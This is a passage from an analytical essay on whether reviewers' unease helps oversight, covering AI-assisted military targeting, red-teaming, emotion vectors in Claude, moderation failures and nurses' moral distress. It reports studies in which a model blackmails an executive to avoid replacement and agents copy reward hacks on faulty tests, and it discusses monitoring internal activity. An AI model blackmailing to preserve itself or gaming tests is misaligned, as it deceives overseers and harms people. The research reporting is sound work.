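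In the Uruzgan case, someone did warn that children were present, which was a factual observation rather than a feeling. The analysts could pass the warning on but had no power to stop the attack.

Unease can also come years later. In 2015, Michael Haas, a former drone operator, compared the work to stepping on ants without giving it another thought. That year, he and three other Air Force veterans wrote to Obama asking him to rethink the drone programme. Haas's feelings hadn't stopped him at the time, but they may have contributed to this public objection to the whole operation. If a machine had done his job, nobody could have written his part of the letter.

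We know even less about how supervising autonomous weapons affects people. *Conscientious Centaurs*, published by Marine Corps University, notes that research on the moral and psychological effects is sparse.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the Lavender system for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on its output almost as if it were a human decision. They also said that an internal check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, it would have misidentified about 3,700 people.

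The reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target was checking that the target was male, because the armed groups had few or no women fighters. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a militant. Even a reviewer full of sympathy would have had no way to tell which men were in the 10% that the system had marked wrongly.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also denied having a policy of killing people in their homes. But calling Lavender a database doesn't show how much time analysts spent on each name, and analysts could skip an independent examination even if a rule requires it. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check either account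 against records of individual decisions.

Some commentators treat Lavender as an example of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, because they don't count cases in which people couldn't reasonably have checked the system's output as automation bias. They call the deaths examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system to the extent that they resulted from reviewers having no time to verify a target or act on what they found. On this view, the blame falls on whoever set the pace of review.

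Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, which 50 analysts could finish in just over four hours. At an hour per name, the same analysts would need 74 ten-hour days. Even if it told its analysts to be more sceptical, an army that wanted the list in a week would still have to hire several hundred more of them, review fewer names or give up on a real check.

Jovchevski and colleagues apply their distinction unevenly. They cite the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed three airmen, as a case of automation bias. But Cummings reports that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and weren't well trained. A defender could reply that the operators already knew some of the displays were wrong, so they didn't need long to find a reason for doubt. Still, the design was worse than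 Lavender's in one respect. A Lavender reviewer had to approve a target, whereas a Patriot operator had to object in time, so an operator who felt uneasy but said nothing for those few seconds would in effect have consented.

The absence of emotion might also have played a part. The soldier who said that the machine "did it coldly" had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he said the machine's coldness made the work easier. Arkin could take his account as evidence that a machine protects civilians from a grieving man's anger, but Cummings could take it as a description of a moral buffer.

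### From Syria and Somalia to Iran

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. The commander still made the decision to attack, but the software had added a target during a raid, when there was little time to find out who was in the vehicle.

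Shabibi's investigation with the monitoring group Airwars also covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years before and after:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

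(The last row follows from the other two.)

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. If the death rate per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven also wasn't the only change, since Donald Trump loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia in 2017 by declaring it an "area of active hostilities". Shabibi accepts that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it. The figures don't support claims that Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that it caused the increase either.

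The scale is now much larger. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Maven Smart System suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

On that first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and thought outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Bloomberg later reported that at least 123 children were killed.

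Reports disagree about how far AI was to blame. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame human error. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Lawfare published an argument that the underlying fault was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, with or without AI. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because people can fail to update a database and software that uses it can then lead to a strike based on their mistake before anyone checks it.

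A more emotional reviewer probably would not have saved the school. Semafor reports that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military unless they compared newer satellite images with older ones. They may have seen a roof inside what their records listed as a naval base, which is not a disturbing sight. Someone who had seen children in the playground would surely have objected, but that person would have had evidence that the building was a school as well as an emotional reaction.

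Evidence of the school was available before the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school had its own website and that a wall had separated it from the base by 2016. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the note because their systems weren't connected.

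Haste is only part of the explanation. If comparing old and new images of a site takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. That may have been impossible once the war had begun. But by then the military had had about ten years to notice the wall, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

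More than 120 days after the strike, officials had still not given a final public account of it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

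### Missing emotion, missing time and missing authority

If a reviewer approves a strike that she should have stopped, she may have felt nothing, had no time to check, or had no power to refuse. An army could find out which by planting mistakes in an exercise. Suppose it gives officers a set of target files, 20 of which are wrong in ways that a careful reader could detect. The officers have either 20 seconds or ten minutes per file, and record any unease before they decide. These invented results would point to different problems:

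| What is missing | Uneasy in 20 seconds (of 20) | Uneasy in ten minutes | Rejected in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Authority to refuse | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Emotion, and it matters | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Emotion, but it doesn't matter | 4 | 4 | 14 |

In the last row, the officers feel little but still find the mistakes by reading the files, so the army has lost nothing by making them calm. The exercise would also need many correct targets to measure false alarms. To test the effect of distance, the army could show half the officers a map marker and the other half close-up video of the people at the site.

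No such experiment seems to exist, so real cases have to serve as a rough guide. In the Lavender case, as Abraham's sources describe it, the people reviewing targets mainly lacked time. The crews over Uruzgan and Kabul had hours, but the analysts who saw children in Uruzgan lacked authority. In Minab, the people who approved the target lacked a fact that someone else had recorded. Neither sympathy nor the power to refuse would have fixed this fourth kind of failure. None of these cases clearly shows that missing emotion was decisive, but that may partly reflect what investigators look for, since they can find an old photograph or a lost note in the files but no record that an officer felt nothing.

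A reviewer who is short of time can also look callous. In 20 seconds, she doesn't get far enough into a file to be troubled by it, even though she would be horrified after ten minutes. Giving her more time is a safer first remedy than trying to make her feel more, because time also helps a reviewer whose feelings are misleading.

Authority is harder to provide than time because it depends on what happens to people who use it. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but a mistaken target file looks lawful. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, observes that competition with China has made people fear that hesitation will become a strategic liability. An officer who delays 50 strikes to prevent one mistake may then look like a bad officer, even if preventing the mistake was worth the delay. Filler worries most that commanders will use AI as a pretext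 for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Cummings had a similar fear about APACHE.

Keeping a person in control doesn't always solve the problem, though. In a later article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings warns that "meaningful human control" can mean giving people tasks at which they are very likely to make deadly mistakes. For example, an operator who has a few seconds to abort an attack through a poor video link may feel the full weight of the decision and still get it wrong.

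A rule can supply some of the authority that an individual lacks. Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam designed software that adds up unexpected harm to civilians as a "guilt" score and withdraws weapons from a robot as the score rises. The software feels nothing, but it serves one function of guilt. A human command could adopt a similar rule and suspend a type of strike after a grave mistake until someone outside the chain of command had investigated. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), writes that the Pentagon has no rule requiring such a pause, even though it made Maven a permanent programme in March. A stop rule would not have protected the children in Minab, because it takes effect only after the first disaster, but it could protect people near the next target in the same outdated database.

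## What do human red-teamers notice that automated tests miss?

Red-teamers try to find an AI system's faults before it harms anyone, whereas a stop rule takes effect only after a disaster. They first have to think of something that could go wrong, because they have no queue of items to judge. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teams, divides their work into four steps: guessing at the risks, designing tests for them, running the tests and proposing remedies.

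A human red-teamer might do better than an automated test at guessing which prompts to try, because she knows how people behave. Or she might be better at noticing problems in the answers, because one of them bothers her. The claim that oversight depends on reviewers' unease concerns only this second ability. If people are better only at guessing which prompts to try, that is a reason to keep using their imagination and experience, but not to expose them to disturbing answers.

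### Playing the wrongdoer

Suppose a company asks Maya to test a chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people. Her list of harms covers violence, hate, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. She first plays a man who wants to frighten his former wife, and records that the chatbot refuses to help. Then she plays a widower who plans to spend the weekend with his sister. The chatbot replies that it will miss him, and asks whether his sister has ever really understood him. Nothing on the list covers this reply, but it makes Maya uneasy, and she writes that the chatbot is discouraging a lonely man from seeing his family.

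A moderator could have had the same reaction to a transcript, but she wouldn't have had to play the angry husband. Pendse and colleagues think playing a role like this creates its own risks. They cite research showing that American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Red-teamers don't kill anyone, but in a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when participants communicated with the learner only by text.

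The evidence about red-teamers comes mainly from interviews and press accounts, which describe guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts but can't show how common these are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured its testers' wellbeing in one project and found that they felt positive about the work. In the interviews that Pendse and colleagues cite, people who were better at red-teaming felt worse about themselves. Good testers presumably make the system fail more often, so their distress may well be associated with real faults. But a tester who gets the answer she was trying for already knows that the system failed, so her guilt adds no new information to the record.

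Playing a role could also weaken the signal. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who began to mistake their characters' thoughts for their own, and moderators who adopted fringe views they had repeatedly seen. If Maya spends weeks thinking like a manipulator, the chatbot's remark about the sister may start to seem normal to her.

Pendse and colleagues propose safeguards from other professions, such as actors' routines for leaving a role behind, more varied assignments, and confidential support from people who know the work. They suggest less stressed testers might also be more inventive, but nobody has tested this yet.

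### Automated tests and lists of harms

In a typical automated test, one model writes prompts, the system being tested answers them, and another model grades the answers. The first model may then use the grades to revise its prompts. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the usual reasons for automating (efficiency, scale and sparing people from distressing material), but warns that testers who rely too much on automation may lose some of their agency.

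This arrangement suits harms that are already on a list. Each entry gives the first model a target and the grader a criterion, and the models can try thousands of variations. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a system that wrote test cases for 314 risk categories. Against one small Llama model, its success rate was 90%, compared with 21% for human-curated test cases. Its prompts covered about as wide a range as the human set. But the human set was a fixed benchmark, so the result doesn't show how the system would compare with a person who could try again after each refusal.

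*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automation succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that required systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. However, each challenge had a predefined measure of success, so the success rates count only the faults that the challenges were designed to find. They can't show whether people find kinds of harm that machines overlook.

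People choose which harms to test for even when machines do the testing. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Some instructions just told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others defined many categories. They then adapted the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms, and had an AI attacker follow each version against five models. The kind of harm named typically changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of model to attack (1.31).

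More precise instructions did not always make attacks more successful. As the researchers narrowed the target within each type of harm, the attacker's success rate fell from 19% to 15% for harms to people's autonomy and from 15% to 13% for physical harms. For psychological harms, it fell and then rose. A company that finds few harmful answers may therefore have a safe system or unsuitable instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming in general, that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low.

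### Harms that nobody has listed

Lists can limit human testers too. In the interviews reported in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner had set out 22 categories before testing began, and others took theirs from existing datasets. These practitioners considered their tests diverse because the tests covered every category, but tests chosen this way leave out any risk that isn't on the list. Maya could have made the same mistake by recording the chatbot's answer to the widower as a pass.

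Good red teams go beyond their lists. According to *Organization Matters*, they also draw on what they know about a system's defences and its users, from malicious people to vulnerable ones. One reason is that the people who defend a system often see the list in advance and strengthen the system against everything on it, so testers have to find something new. But a team that gets credit only for finding new faults may not test the known ones thoroughly.

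Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, whereas red-teamers can explore new abilities and help define new categories of harm. For example, because the latest models may be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the team considered how someone could use them to manipulate people, and then tested for it.

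This is good evidence that people add to the list, but weak evidence for the claim about unease. Microsoft's team says it started from the models' new abilities, and a person can reason from a new ability to a new danger without feeling anything. The other studies cite context, experience and creativity as the reasons. The testers may also have been uneasy, but nobody measured it.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by removing 30 of the list's 314 categories and giving the shortened list to both human and automated testers. Each time the human testers found a harm outside the list, they would record, before naming it, whether they had planned to look for it or an answer had bothered them first. Suppose they rediscovered 20 of the 30 missing categories, 14 by planning and six because an answer bothered them. Only those of the six that the automated testers missed would support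 the claim.

People might need to discover each kind of harm only once. After a red-teamer reports that a chatbot discouraged a widower from visiting his family, her employer can add "isolating the user" to its list of harms to test for, and a machine can check for it in a thousand conversations. That removes most of the need for her to keep reading such answers, but someone still has to notice the next harm that isn't on the list.

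### What the grader looks for

Automated testing still exposes people to disturbing material. Feffer and colleagues' system spared them from playing the wrongdoer, but when they read some of its output, they encountered stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may even concentrate the worst material on human testers, by leaving them the fringe cases that were rare in the models' training data.

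Feffer and colleagues had 20,812 usable answers, too many to read by hand, so an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had complied with the harmful request in a way someone could act on. That standard is sensible for requests for dangerous instructions, but if a chatbot refused such a request and humiliated the person who made it, a judge following the standard would have no reason to give the answer a high score.

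About 17,200 answers didn't count as successful attacks. If few of them contain harms that the scoring doesn't cover, a person who reads a random sample will miss most of those harms. She needs a way to choose what to read, such as picking answers on which several graders disagree.

Before replacing human graders, an employer would want to know how often an AI grader agrees with people about offensive or cruel answers. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a single AI judge, and none of these comparisons measured such agreement. A single agreement figure could also be misleading. Suppose people consider 50 of 1,000 answers cruel:

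| AI grader | Cruel answers flagged (of 50) | Other answers flagged (of 950) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Flags doubtful answers | 40 | 60 | 93% |

The useless grader agrees with people more often because most answers aren't cruel. An employer would need to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, using answers that break no listed rule. It would also have to decide whose opinion counts as correct, since people would probably disagree about the chatbot's remark to the widower, as moderators do about some posts.

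### Emotion-like representations in Claude

If human unease helps find new harms, something inside a model might help in the same way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity across the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, called a vector, that they could look for while the model was doing other things.

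The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the activity changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The "angry" pattern became active when a user asked how to get young, poorer players to spend more on a game with elements of chance, and when the model refused to help make a product addictive to children.

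The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, which they call steering. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it to zero. They used an early version of the model because the finished one recognised the test too often.

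Weakening the "nervous" pattern also made blackmail more common. Without steering, the model usually expressed some ethical concern even when it went ahead, but when the pattern was weakened, it seemed confident and expressed few reservations. The concern it usually expressed looks like the reluctance Bernard Williams wanted in politicians. However, the act was wrong in every trial, as in Milgram's experiments, so the test can't show whether the pattern holds the model back more from wrong acts than from justified ones.

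Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this term is too strong. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that nothing comparable happens in the model, because its processing has the same structure whatever the input. In their view, Sofroniew and colleagues found learned concepts of emotions, which influence the model's output much as any other feature of the context does.

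They may be right, but a signal can be useful without being an emotion. The hospital software CONCERN, for example, relied on what nurses did rather than what they felt. An employer needs to know whether the patterns are more active for harmful answers than for harmless ones.

### Could a model's internal activity serve as an alarm?

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal patterns for emotions such as "desperate" or "angry" while it is in use, and sending a case to a person when one becomes very active. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more, but its written reasoning showed no obvious sign of desperation. Monitoring internal activity might therefore detect something that a person reading the text would miss.

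The gambling game example is less encouraging, because the model had already written that the request was concerning by the time the "angry" pattern was active. A warning adds little if it appears only after the model has recognised a harm. It would be more useful if it appeared on answers the model was about to approve, as Maya's unease did. To test whether any pattern does this, a developer could have a model grade 1,000 answers, take those it considered harmless, and check whether any pattern was more active on the ones people later judged cruel.

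False alarms would also be a problem. The patterns represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, and they respond to fictional characters as well as to the assistant's own role. A monitor might therefore flag a story about a furious man as a model's reaction to a cruel request. However, the researchers found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, which might help to distinguish these cases.

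The training that turned the basic text-predicting model into an assistant also changed these patterns, making ones such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and ones such as "spiteful" and "exuberant" less active. A developer who trains an assistant to be more cheerful might unintentionally weaken its alarm. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained not to express negative emotions may learn to conceal them instead.

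### Ending abusive conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic also gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service in rare cases of persistent abuse (Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025)). It did so mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether they have any moral status, and described the feature as a precaution with little downside. In the same announcement, it reported that in tests before release, one of the models had shown a consistent "aversion to harm" in what it said and chose to do.

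Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic's usage policy now prohibits repeated and needless cruelty towards its models. Anthropic enforces this mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The policy still allows ordinary frustration and legitimate testing, so red-teamers can continue to play abusive users.

None of this shows that Claude is distressed, since a developer can train a model to leave a conversation whether or not the model feels anything. Claude's ability to end conversations also isn't much of a substitute for a reviewer's alarm. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the feature operates after several refusals, when the model has already identified the requests as harmful. The reporter tried to trigger it, and Claude kept chatting. Ending a conversation also doesn't tell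 anyone what was wrong with it. If an automated tester stopped whenever the material became cruel enough, its employer would lose the answers that mattered most.

### Do machines get used to wrongdoing?

Seeing wrongdoing may change what a model does, even though a model doesn't get tired during a shift. The best recent evidence is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

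Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
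| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

Most of the change came with the first cheat and depended on what the agents learned about it. This doesn't look much like human desensitisation, in which reactions weaken a little with each repetition. When the record included an audit that had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%, so acceptance seems to have worked as permission. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest code could pass, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats.

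The effect was also easier to undo than a moderator's numbness. After working on one problem with an accepted cheat in view, 70% of agents also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An employer can therefore remove most of the effect by starting a new conversation, but it has no equivalent for Dana after eight months of viewing beatings.

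These agents cheated readily as workers, but when Vaid had the same model review other agents' submissions in one experiment, it approved only one of 172 cheats. So a model can recognise, as a reviewer, a violation it would often commit as a worker. Its verdicts didn't fully protect the team, since 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheats went on to cheat.

Vaid didn't test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading a series of approved cheats. A developer could test this by having an AI grader judge the same 100 answers after a history of approved cruelty, after a history of harmless answers, and in a new conversation for each answer. If the history of approved cruelty made the grader more lenient, using new conversations would be a simple fix. It wouldn't help if the developer had trained the grader on past approvals, because the leniency could then be part of the model.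 Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats that enter training data have lasting effects.

Objections from honest agents did help, particularly when they came early. When the record showed a cheat but not whether the system had accepted it, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about a cheat that the system had already accepted.

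## Can reviewers' alarm be kept and acted on without injuring them?

Objections among Vaid's agents did little good once the system had accepted a cheat. People's objections can fail similarly if they reach someone who has already decided or never reach anyone with the power to act. In two cases from 2026, the process failed at different points.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a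 secondary school, and then killed herself.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Other outlets' summaries of its story disagree about who decided not to. According to The Standard, some employees thought the chats indicated real violence and urged the company's leaders to call the police, but the leaders refused. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management, whereas Fortune (2026) attributes it to the employees who debated the case.

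People who were at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI in September. They allege that its investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. Bond does not quote him denying that any investigator wanted to call the police.

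These accounts describe what the employees concluded but not what they felt. Kwon came closest to describing feelings when he said that some of his staff's decisions could stay with them "for the rest of their lives". The case is therefore better evidence about whether a warning leads to action than about whether feelings produce the warning.

O'Leary wrote that the account hadn't met the threshold for a referral to the police because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may plan an attack without discussing the target, means and timing. She wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. So if some employees did urge a referral, the company now agrees with them, and the mistake was in the rule. Reviewers' unease is supposed to be most useful when a rule is mistaken.

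But one terrible outcome can't show that the employees' alarm was generally accurate. Suppose they argue for reporting 500 accounts in a year, and one of those users later attacks someone. Reporting all 500 would give the police one chance to prevent an attack, but it would also send them after 499 people who weren't going to hurt anyone. The Standard reports that OpenAI kept its threshold high because broader alerts could cause unintended harm. Outsiders can't judge how accurate the alarm was because they don't know how often employees raised it about harmless users. They also can't be sure that the police would have prevented the shooting.

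*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. The company later discovered that the user had opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that it hadn't reported the first account, according to DW. British Columbia's government is also suing for negligence, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

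OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and can dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts, and the company notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. Users can appeal against a ban, but the document describes no way for a reviewer to appeal against a decision not to notify the police.

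A record of such disagreements would have been useful even if the leaders had overruled staff every time. O'Leary writes that the company began working with outside experts several months before her letter, and therefore before the shooting, but she doesn't say when the looser criteria took effect. If they were in force by January, OpenAI could have applied them to old cases, starting with the ones its staff had argued about.

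### Meta's smart glasses

Meta sells glasses with a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. It hired Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, to label some of the footage so that its AI would interpret images better. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026) reports that on 27 February two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into what Sama's workers had seen. The footage showed people's credit card details, and it showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex.

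Software didn't identify any of this as a problem. Some of the images may have been taken by accident, because the glasses can wrongly detect "Hey Meta" and start capturing, as UploadVR explains. Meta says it filters the data to remove identifying information, but a class action in California alleges that workers could still recognise some faces.

PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) quotes a worker who told the newspapers, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." The worker's task was to label images, but this remark is a moral observation about consent. An annotator could label every object in a bathroom correctly without recording that the person in it hadn't agreed to be seen. PetaPixel also reports that some workers felt unable to refuse assignments.

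Part of the wrong here was that strangers in Nairobi were watching. Automated labelling would have spared the people in the footage that intrusion, but it would also have removed the workers who told the public about it, while the glasses continued to record people without their knowledge.

The workers' complaints had consequences after the press reported them. BBC News, in a story republished by MyJoyOnline, reports that Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta and Kenya's regulator began an investigation. Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended the contract, and Sama said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs as a result. The workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

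Meta says Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama says nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement thinks Meta wanted to stop workers from speaking out, and told the BBC that the standards were "standards of secrecy". The timing is consistent with his view, but Meta could also have ended the contract over a real failure that the investigation exposed. Whatever the reason, annotators elsewhere can see what happened to the people who spoke and to their colleagues.

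The class action is ongoing. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reports that the plaintiffs expanded it on 31 August to include bystanders whom the glasses recorded. Meta disputes the allegations, which the plaintiffs haven't proved in court, and says it reviews data from its AI assistant the same way many other companies do.

### Moral distress in nursing

In his 1984 book *Nursing Practice*, the philosopher Andrew Jameton distinguished moral distress from two other kinds of moral problem that nurses face. A nurse experiences moral distress when she knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it "nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". She has moral uncertainty when she isn't sure which values apply, or even what the problem is, and she faces a moral dilemma when two principles support incompatible actions.

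Dana's unease at the stairwell clip comes before she has reached a verdict and may help her reach the right one. Moral distress comes later, when a reviewer has made up her mind but can't act. It is therefore mainly evidence about the fourth condition, that unease leads to action. If many reviewers feel it, they probably have trouble getting their objections heard.

Jameton's definition assumes that the nurse is right. Megan-Jane Johnstone and Alison Hutchinson made this one of their objections in a 2015 article asking whether nursing should abandon the concept. A nurse may be distressed because doctors are continuing a treatment she considers futile, while the patient wants every extra day. It is safer to say that moral distress shows someone *believes* the institution is preventing the right action. That belief is a good reason to investigate, but it may turn out to be wrong.

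Hospitals can measure moral distress with a questionnaire that Elizabeth Epstein and colleagues published in 2019. It lists 27 situations, such as continuing aggressive treatment because a family insists, even though the respondent thinks it is against the patient's interests. Staff rate how often each situation occurs and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding the results gives a total score of up to 432.

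An employer using such a score as evidence about itself would need to keep the frequency and distress ratings separate. Suppose a situation occurs often (3) and distresses staff greatly (4), so it contributes 12 points to the total. If resilience training halves the distress, the contribution falls to 6, though the situation is just as common and patients are no better off. If the hospital instead reduces the situation's frequency from 3 to 1, the contribution falls to 4. Both changes lower the total, so a manager who looked only at that number might choose the training because it is easier.

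Some hospitals treat distress as a reason to examine how a unit works. In 2017, Hamric and Epstein described a service at the University of Virginia that does this. Staff can ask for a consultation, and the consultants meet the team to find out what is causing the distress and what prevents people from acting. Hamric and Epstein found that a request usually begins with a particular patient but most often points to a deeper problem in the unit or the wider system.

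There is some evidence that acting on these problems changes patients' care. Lucia Wocial and colleagues (2017) evaluated weekly meetings at which staff in a children's intensive care unit discussed the goals of treatment for patients who had been there for more than ten days. They compared 60 of these patients with 66 from before the meetings began. With the meetings, stays were shorter after adjustment for how ill the children were, and more children had orders not to attempt resuscitation (28% against 11%). More died in hospital (25% against 9%), but mortality after 30 days and after a year didn't change. This fits the staff's belief that some treatment had only been prolonging death, though the groups were small and other things may have changed between the periods.

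The benefit to staff was less clear. Their overall moral distress was lower after the meetings began, but the difference could have been due to chance, and only three items on the questionnaire fell by a statistically significant amount. In 2021, Georgina Morley and colleagues reviewed research on reducing moral distress and found that most of it was methodologically weak. Evidence from nursing shows that an institution can collect this signal and investigate it, but not that doing so reliably makes staff feel better or that the staff are usually right.

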